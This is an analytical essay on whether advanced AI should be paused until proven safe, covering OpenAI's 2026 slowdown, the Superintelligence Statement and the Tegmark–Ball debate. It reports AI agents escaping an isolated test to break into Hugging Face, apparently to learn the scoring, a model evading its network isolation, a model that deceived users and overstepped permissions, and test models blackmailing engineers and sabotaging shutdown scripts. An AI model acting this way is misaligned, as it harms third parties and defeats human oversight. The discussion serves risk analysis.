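OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives two reasons for slowing the company's work. The first is preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level, a danger nobody had ruled out at that point. The second is an actual incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face.

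During a hacking test, OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which distributes AI models and data to other developers. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with an unreleased model that played a key role and that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra was not involved.

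The incident establishes more than a missing demonstration of safety could, because it shows that these systems were able to break into a real company and, under the conditions of the test, did so although nobody had asked them to attack it. It was not a freak event, since GPT-5.6 Sol often fell for the traps OpenAI set later. But the agents had been instructed to develop attacks as part of the test, and they ran without the public version's safeguards, which OpenAI believes would have prevented the intrusion. The incident is therefore weak evidence about what the same models would do when given an ordinary task, such as planning a holiday.

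It also shows the limits of a favourable rating. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical, which meant only that the model had not reached one very demanding standard. The rating did not show that the model was unable to do serious damage by itself, though a reader might have taken it that way.

Containment failed again on 20 September. A model in training used a faulty network setting to get round its isolation and gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access and has built a system that can halt their output within 35 seconds. In November California sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, who alleged that the Hugging Face intrusion was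 one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September, before anyone outside the company could use it. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by Thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra. It was more deceptive, not always telling users the truth about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

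Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would often exceed its authority in real use. If nobody tests it, the chance remains 10%. Now suppose OpenAI gives it a test that nine in ten well-behaved models would pass but only three in ten badly behaved ones would. A badly behaved model is seven times as likely to fail this test as a well-behaved one, so a failure raises the chance to about 44%. Describing GPT-6.1 Astra as merely "not proven safe" understates the evidence against it.

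That evidence concerns dishonesty and overreach in one model. It does not show that GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused a catastrophe or that its faults cannot be fixed, and OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base. Altman described the decision to withhold the model as part of the normal course of business, since it would not have been good for users. A company can withhold a product for commercial reasons that coincide with safety, so the decision is weaker evidence than the test results behind it.

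### Developers that publish no safety case

Economists' disclosure argument is that buyers should suspect a seller who could easily prove quality but stays silent. This does not yet apply well to AI developers, because a safety case for a leading model is expensive, nobody agrees on what a good one looks like, and a full account of the safeguards could help attackers. Suppose that 20% of developers with acceptably safe systems would publish a safety case, and 5% of other developers would. The lack of a published case then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.2, which raises a 20% probability of danger to only 23%.

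Publication does not prove much either if nobody can check what is published. The 2025 commentary *ChatGPT Agent* called OpenAI's standard for protecting its models from theft so vague that a claim to have met it was "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". A careless developer that can exaggerate without being found out may publish as readily as a careful one.

Outside assessors can strengthen the argument. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from employees that it cannot confirm independently, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing it, and it may tell readers if OpenAI declines. Readers will then know that the company chose not to confirm something, although it might have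 an innocent reason.

The lack of a safety case would be stronger evidence of danger if every developer had to make one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a capability threshold. For the first threshold, they suggest focusing on whether people can still monitor the model. They left open how anyone would enforce this. If the practice became normal and, say, 80% of developers with acceptably safe systems and 10% of other developers had an accepted case, the lack of one would multiply the odds of danger by 4.5, raising a probability of 20% to 53%.

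## Calls to ban superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

Some campaigners want more than a safety case for each new model, and ask governments to forbid the most advanced systems until scientists agree that developers can build them safely. The best-known demand of this kind is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for the technology and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*, and more than 71,000 had signed by July 2026.

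The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. They signed for different reasons. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, has said that national security figures feared losing control of the technology, some politicians feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders feared for human dignity. The number of signatures therefore does not measure how many people expect superintelligence to kill everyone.

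### What the signatories left open

The text doesn't specify whose agreement would make a consensus or how many scientists could dissent. Dozens of scientific bodies thought there was a consensus that GM crops were safe, but more than 300 researchers signed a statement denying that there was one.

The statement also doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, and its signatories differ on this. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, quotes Bengio as wanting AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even through malicious use, a standard that no drug or kitchen knife meets. The computer scientist Stuart Russell asks only for "adequate safety measures". The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, says he signed because the risk should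 be very low, though not zero, before superintelligence is built.

Russell also says that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". It is also unclear which technology would be prohibited. The Statement describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release uses "most". An AI that surpassed everyone at mathematics, programming and law but was poor at running a business might be superintelligence only under the press release's definition.

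The demand for public support has little to do with safety, since the public could reject a safe system or welcome a dangerous one. In the institute's poll, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark used the second figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but a person can want regulation and still want to win the race.

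### Tegmark's comparison with drugs

Tegmark defended the Statement in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The podcast Doom Debates released the debate on 21 November 2025 as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), and Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* has a transcript.

Tegmark noted that companies must satisfy independent experts before they sell a drug or an aircraft, and that even a sandwich shop needs an inspection. In his view, an American company that had built superintelligence could release it without such a check. He proposed treating AI like these other industries. Lawmakers would list unacceptable outcomes, such as overthrowing the government or helping terrorists make biological weapons, and each company would have to show that its system would not cause them. Lawmakers would not have to define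 superintelligence. The requirements would be light for a translation program and very strict for the most capable systems.

Tegmark put the burden of showing safety on companies because outsiders often cannot say in advance how a product will do harm. Nobody foresaw that thalidomide, a pill against nausea, would stop babies' limbs from growing, so a regulator who needed to know the mechanism of harm before refusing a drug would have approved it. Tegmark wrongly said that thalidomide had maimed more than 100,000 American babies. The true figure is about 17, which supports his argument better because it shows how much harm the FDA prevented by refusing to approve the drug.

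In the debate, Tegmark defended a milder position than the Statement's. Drug regulators weigh benefits against harms, which is why they approve chemotherapy that makes patients very ill. The Statement's conditions do not mention benefits. Drug laws also mainly restrict human testing and sale. A chemist may make a new compound and give it to mice before anyone has shown it is safe, but the Statement would prohibit development itself. Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending that prohibition.

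### Why Ball objected to "until"

Ball surprised his opponents by saying he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never be built. According to thezvi, Ball worried instead about the idea of waiting "until proven safe", because he did not see how research could continue.

He argues that nobody can establish by speculation whether a superintelligence is safe. Somebody has to build at least large parts of it and study them in a controlled setting. If the law forbids everyone from doing so, nobody can gather the evidence and the ban is permanent in practice. If the law exempts one approved group, that group gains a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes him calling this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". A reader of thezvi's post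 objected more broadly, asking whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's conditions.

Tegmark's best counterexample is the nuclear reactor. He says the rules require a company to calculate, before it starts building, that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can do this because they understand the physics and have decades of experience with earlier reactors. Nobody has a comparable theory for large neural networks. Someone might develop one, so Ball has not shown that the condition is impossible to meet, but nobody can say whether that would take five years or a hundred.

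Ball's argument also depends on how much research the ban would stop. A ban on every experiment would keep anyone from demonstrating safety, as the Philippine ban on eggplant trials did, but the Statement would still let scientists experiment on systems short of superintelligence. How much those experiments would help depends on whether a method that controls a weaker system also controls a stronger one.

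His remaining objections are about government. He said he would not worry about a board that voted only on whether a model would take over the world, because he expects it would unanimously approve the next few generations of models. But he thinks unions, professions and other interest groups would soon add requirements, for example that a model must not destroy jobs. In an interview with Robert Wiblin before the Statement appeared, he preferred supervising AI companies, the way regulators supervise banks, to approving each product. These are reasons to distrust a particular way of assigning the burden of proof, and they don't settle how dangerous superintelligence is.

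### What would replace a clinical trial

The drug comparison is persuasive largely because an unproven drug can become an accepted one through testing in stages. Researchers test it on cells and animals, then on a few dozen people, then on several hundred patients, and finally on thousands. In 2006 six healthy men in London received the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that monkeys had tolerated in far larger amounts. Within hours all six were critically ill. They survived, and nobody else received the drug in that trial. Starting with a small group limited the injuries to six people, when the drug could have injured thousands of patients.

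This route works if the harm stays with the volunteers. Tegmark proposed giving a drug like thalidomide to a small number of mothers first, which would have been terrible for their children but would have harmed no others. An engineered mouth bacterium that Ball mentioned would be harder to test this way because, by his account, users pass it on to everyone they kiss. An AI that escaped from its first trial would be worse still. Developers test models in isolation before giving them to a few users and then to the public, but isolation failed twice at OpenAI in 2026.

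Drug researchers also test the same molecule at every stage. A new generation of AI is more like a new molecule than a larger dose of the old one, so the previous generation's clean safety record is only partial evidence that the new one is safe.

A simple model shows how this can mislead. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of the next ten generations of AI will escape human control, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. Each then has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the first five prove harmless, the chance that any of the ten is dangerous falls from 50% to 33%, but the chance that the sixth is dangerous rises from 5% to 6.7% (0.05 / 0.75). People would have good reason to feel safer about AI in general and slightly less safe about the next release.

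This assumes the danger arrives without warning. If earlier generations show milder versions of the same fault, developers can learn from them and stop. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 was such a warning, and it suggests that at least some dangerous behaviour appears before it becomes catastrophic. A staged trial for AI would therefore need a rule, written before it starts, for what counts as a warning. Drug trials have such rules, and a company that breaks them can lose its approval.

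### When sceptics use the same argument

Ball said in the debate that nobody had produced persuasive evidence of how AI would cause human extinction, and that anyone who wants a new licensing system carries a high burden of proof. This is a reasonable view about lawmaking, but using it as a reason to believe that AI is safe would mean inferring safety from a lack of evidence of danger, which needs the same examination as the reverse inference.

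The blogger Scott Alexander named an extreme version in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, which is to reason from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. Cowen was closer to recommending that society go ahead with AI than to predicting a good outcome, and his recommendation may be right even if nobody knows how things will turn out. But not knowing what will happen is no more a reason for optimism than for fear.

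To see what the lack of proof of danger is worth, let d be the chance that an accepted demonstration of danger would exist by now if AI were dangerous, and g the chance that one would exist although it was safe. Its absence multiplies the odds of danger by

(1 − d) / (1 − g)

For a claim about existing systems, d can be high. If today's chatbots could overthrow a government, somebody would probably have shown it. With d at 0.9 and g at 0.01, a 10% suspicion falls to 1.1%. For a system that nobody has built, d is much lower. As Tegmark told Ball, nobody could have observed an extinction and still be there to debate it. With d at 0.2 and g at 0.02, the suspicion falls only from 10% to 8.3%, so the sceptics have a point, but a small one.

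Critics also call the danger science fiction. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to a call for an international treaty, describes runaway AI as "a persistent trope" of the genre. Moon landings were also a trope of science fiction, as Tegmark pointed out, and we can't judge how probable an idea is from its origin.

Ball himself has handled missing evidence better than this. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from AI, because he saw no sign that existing models were close to helping with biological weapons. He said at the time that a model capable of deliberate, step-by-step reasoning would change his mind. OpenAI released such a model, o1, around the time the governor vetoed the bill. Ball then raised his estimate of the risk, and the following year he supported a narrower bill, SB 53.

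### Evidence about AI itself

People who fear superintelligence have reasons that do not depend on the lack of a demonstration of safety. The main theoretical reason is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a capable system with even slightly wrong goals would have a motive to resist correction. Tegmark adds that machines able to do research, mine metals and run robot factories would no longer need people. This is a plausible mechanism for harm, which critics of mobile phones lack, but it doesn't show how often training produces such goals or how hard they would be to detect.

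Some AI behaviour already fits the theory. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, alont's 2026 reply to an essay by Ball, lists models that tried to blackmail an engineer in safety tests and others that sabotaged the scripts meant to shut them down. It also describes ROME, an agent from researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, which left its isolated environment during training and began mining cryptocurrency without being told to. Researchers designed the blackmail tests to tempt the models, so the results do not show how often models would do this in ordinary use. ROME is stronger evidence because its makers were not looking for such behaviour. These cases make misaligned AI more probable, but they are far from showing that it could take over the world.

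Expert estimates vary widely. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate was a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, as bad as human extinction. Few of the researchers had any training in forecasting. Their answers also partly reflect the arguments above, so the survey is not wholly new evidence for someone who has already taken those arguments into account.

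Tegmark cited his own research with three students on a method in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. He said they had found a 92% failure rate even in their most optimistic scenario. The results in their published paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), vary more. The paper models supervision as a contest in four games, and with one assumed gap in ability, the supervisors succeed about 9% of the time in the hardest game and 52% in the easiest. Both figures are worrying for anyone who plans to rely on this method, but neither is the probability of losing control of AI, because developers may use other methods or decline to build a system so far beyond its supervisors.

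There are also independent reasons for confidence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and expect its effects to take decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes can kill. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. An AI will have to perform reliably on smaller tasks before anybody lets it run something important, and one that badly misunderstands its instructions will fail at those first. People can also limit an AI's permissions, monitor it and install fail-safes, none of which requires its goals to be perfect.

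Their argument is strong when applied to an AI that causes a disaster by mistake, but weaker when applied to one that behaves well until it has enough power. It also assumes that people decide how much power an AI gets, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face took access nobody had offered them. That intrusion did not lead to a catastrophe, however, so it does not refute the claim that ordinary defences will usually be enough.

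Ball gives a further reason. He told Wiblin that he put the chance of superintelligence arriving within 20 years at 80% to 90%, but he is reassured by the combination of obstacles he thinks an AI trying to take over would face: it would need money, have to deal with systems too complex to predict, lack knowledge that exists only inside institutions, and keep running into human checks.

alont answers each point separately. Criminals launder money, spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and in 2025 engineers at the chipmaker TSMC were caught photographing more than 1,000 images of secret designs. To answer Ball, though, one has to ask how the obstacles combine. If an AI had an even chance of passing each of the four, and each was a separate test, it would pass them all only about 6% of the time. If the same skill at deceiving people overcame all of them, the chance could be close to 50%. Repeated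 attempts matter as well. At 6% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 70% of the time, unless people noticed an early failure and shut the system down.

### Starting from 90% and from 0.01%

Tegmark and Ball agree that no consensus exists on how to build superintelligence safely. Tegmark put the probability of catastrophe at over 90% if nobody regulates AI, and Ball put it at about 0.01%. According to Cognitive Revolution, Ball later wrote that he had made up his figure on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. They were also answering slightly different questions, since Tegmark meant losing control and Ball meant AI taking over and killing large numbers of people. Even so, their estimates show that people can agree that safety hasn't been demonstrated and still disagree about how likely catastrophe is.

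Suppose that if superintelligence can be safe, there was a 2% chance that scientists would have agreed by now on how to make it so, and that if it is dangerous, there was a 0.5% chance that they would have agreed by mistake. The missing consensus then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.995 / 0.98, or about 1.015:

| Probability of catastrophe before | After counting the missing consensus |
|---|---|
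| 90% | 90.1% |
| 5% | 5.07% |
| 0.01% | 0.01015% |

The two debaters' odds differ by a factor of about 90,000, and their agreement that nobody has demonstrated safety does nothing to close that gap. To raise Ball's probability even to 1%, Tegmark would need evidence about 100 times as probable if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. Evidence about what AI systems do when they have the chance to escape control might be strong enough.

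If Ball is right that nobody can reach a consensus on the safety of superintelligence without building it, the lack of consensus is equally likely whether superintelligence is safe or dangerous, so it isn't evidence either way.

### How much a delay must achieve

People who agree on a probability can still recommend different policies, because the decision also depends on the harms and benefits of a delay. The debate's host, Liron Shapira, oversimplified in thinking that the two debaters would recommend similar policies if they could agree on a probability somewhere in the middle.

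The threshold formula at the start of this discussion compares going ahead with refusing. A temporary ban is a choice between building now and building later. Let one unit be a year of the benefits that safe superintelligence would bring. Tegmark said he would be content to wait 20 years, which costs 20 units. Let L be everything that a catastrophe would cost, including the lost benefits. If the delay lowers the probability of catastrophe from p to q, waiting is worthwhile, roughly, when

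(p − q) × L > 20

The table assumes that 20 years of research would halve the risk. The values of L are invented, and are higher when the loss is more permanent or more people are counted.

| Cost of a catastrophe (L) | Fall in risk needed | Verdict at 0.01% | Verdict at 5% | Verdict at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100: the world recovers | 20 percentage points | Build | Build | Wait |
| 1,000: no recovery, counting mainly people alive today | 2 points | Build | Wait | Wait |
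| 1,000,000: no recovery, counting future generations | 0.002 points | Wait | Wait | Wait |

At Tegmark's probability, waiting is the better choice in every row. At 5%, it depends on whether the world could recover. In the last row even Ball's 0.01% is enough to justify waiting, so someone who counts all future generations can support a delay while thinking a catastrophe extremely unlikely. The ruin argument against GM crops uses the same reasoning and has the same weakness. With L at a million, any small chance that the ban itself causes lasting harm becomes just as important. Ball fears a future in which a few people control AI and most others have no power. If a ban made a permanent tyranny of that kind even slightly more likely, waiting might not be the better choice in the last row.

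Every "Wait" in the table also depends on the assumption that delay halves the risk. If researchers would learn nothing about control in 20 more years, waiting would lose 20 units without reducing the risk, and the choice would be between building now and never building. More research time would probably help, but computer chips would also improve, and whoever built superintelligence after the ban might advance faster than anyone could today.

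The loss of 20 units is also open to dispute. Tegmark thinks people could have most of the benefits without superintelligence, from tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars, which he believes could save over a million lives a year. If such tools provided three quarters of the benefits, the delay would lose 5 units, and in the middle row a fall of half a percentage point would justify it. Ball worries that a vague law would also ban a future model that cures diseases and solves old mathematical problems, in which case the delay would still lose all 20 units.

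Then there is the chance that the ban never ends. Ball told Wiblin that early regulation is hard to undo, because institutions and interests grow up around it. If there were a 10% chance of a 20-year ban becoming permanent, and a permanent ban cost 500 units, the average cost would be

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 500 = 68

In the middle row, the risk would then have to fall by 6.8 percentage points, which is impossible for someone who initially puts it at 5%. It is largely true, as people often say, that waiting can be reversed, unlike catastrophe, but how easily a ban can be reversed depends on the politics around it.

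### If somebody else builds it first

A ban also has to stop other people. Take someone who puts the risk at 5% now and 2.5% after a careful delay, and who thinks that a rival working in secret would run a 10% risk. If w is the chance that such a rival builds superintelligence during the ban, the total risk under the ban is

w × 10% + (1 − w) × 2.5%

If w is one in three, this comes to 5%, the same as going ahead now. If w is higher, the ban makes a catastrophe more likely, so no value of L can justify it. In the middle row, where the risk must fall by two points, the ban is worthwhile only if w is below about one in 15. So for someone with moderate views about the danger, the chance of a rival can matter more than the danger itself.

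Tegmark thinks w is low for China. He argues that the Communist Party would never let a company build something able to overthrow it, and cites Elon Musk's account of a meeting in which senior Chinese officials looked dismayed at the idea. This second-hand anecdote is weak evidence, but the motive is real. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, extends the argument to all governments, since none has an interest in a technology that would strip it of its sovereignty. It proposes that the United Kingdom ban superintelligence domestically and then assemble a coalition of states.

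This reasoning assumes that governments believe superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A government that shared Ball's estimate of the risk would see a rival's ban as an opportunity. Britain could affect w only slightly by acting alone, so its ban would be useful mainly for persuading larger countries. A treaty would need inspectors who could find large computing centres, because otherwise each country would have to guess whether the others were complying.

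### Evidence that would end a pause

The usefulness of a call to slow down depends on its conditions for starting again. In 2026 the blogger alont called for a stop to the race towards AI with general, human-level abilities and beyond "until we can pursue it responsibly", and wrote that people need to be "reasonably confident" that a catastrophe will not happen. Reasonable confidence might mean a risk below 10% or below one in a million, and these would lead to very different policies. alont also asks for alignment research, international agreements and honesty about what nobody knows, but a government could do all of these during a pause and still not know whether to end it.

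OpenAI's leaders propose that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before each capability threshold, and suggest that the first test be whether people can still monitor the model. This proposal is easier to apply, particularly the monitoring test, since a developer can try to hide a known fault in a model and see whether the monitors find it. The proposal still needs a pass mark and a judge who does not work for the company.

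Tegmark and Ball came closest to agreement on this point. Tegmark said he would be happy to begin with a single light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government. Ball said that if credible experts turned such fears into a test with an acceptable threshold, the companies would probably run it without a law requiring it. He may be too optimistic about the companies, but his proposal shifts the debate from whether anyone has proved safety to what test result would be good enough. The experts would have to set the highest acceptable probability of losing control, choose warning signs that would stop a trial, and find tests that a model cannot recognise as tests. They have not yet agreed on any of these.
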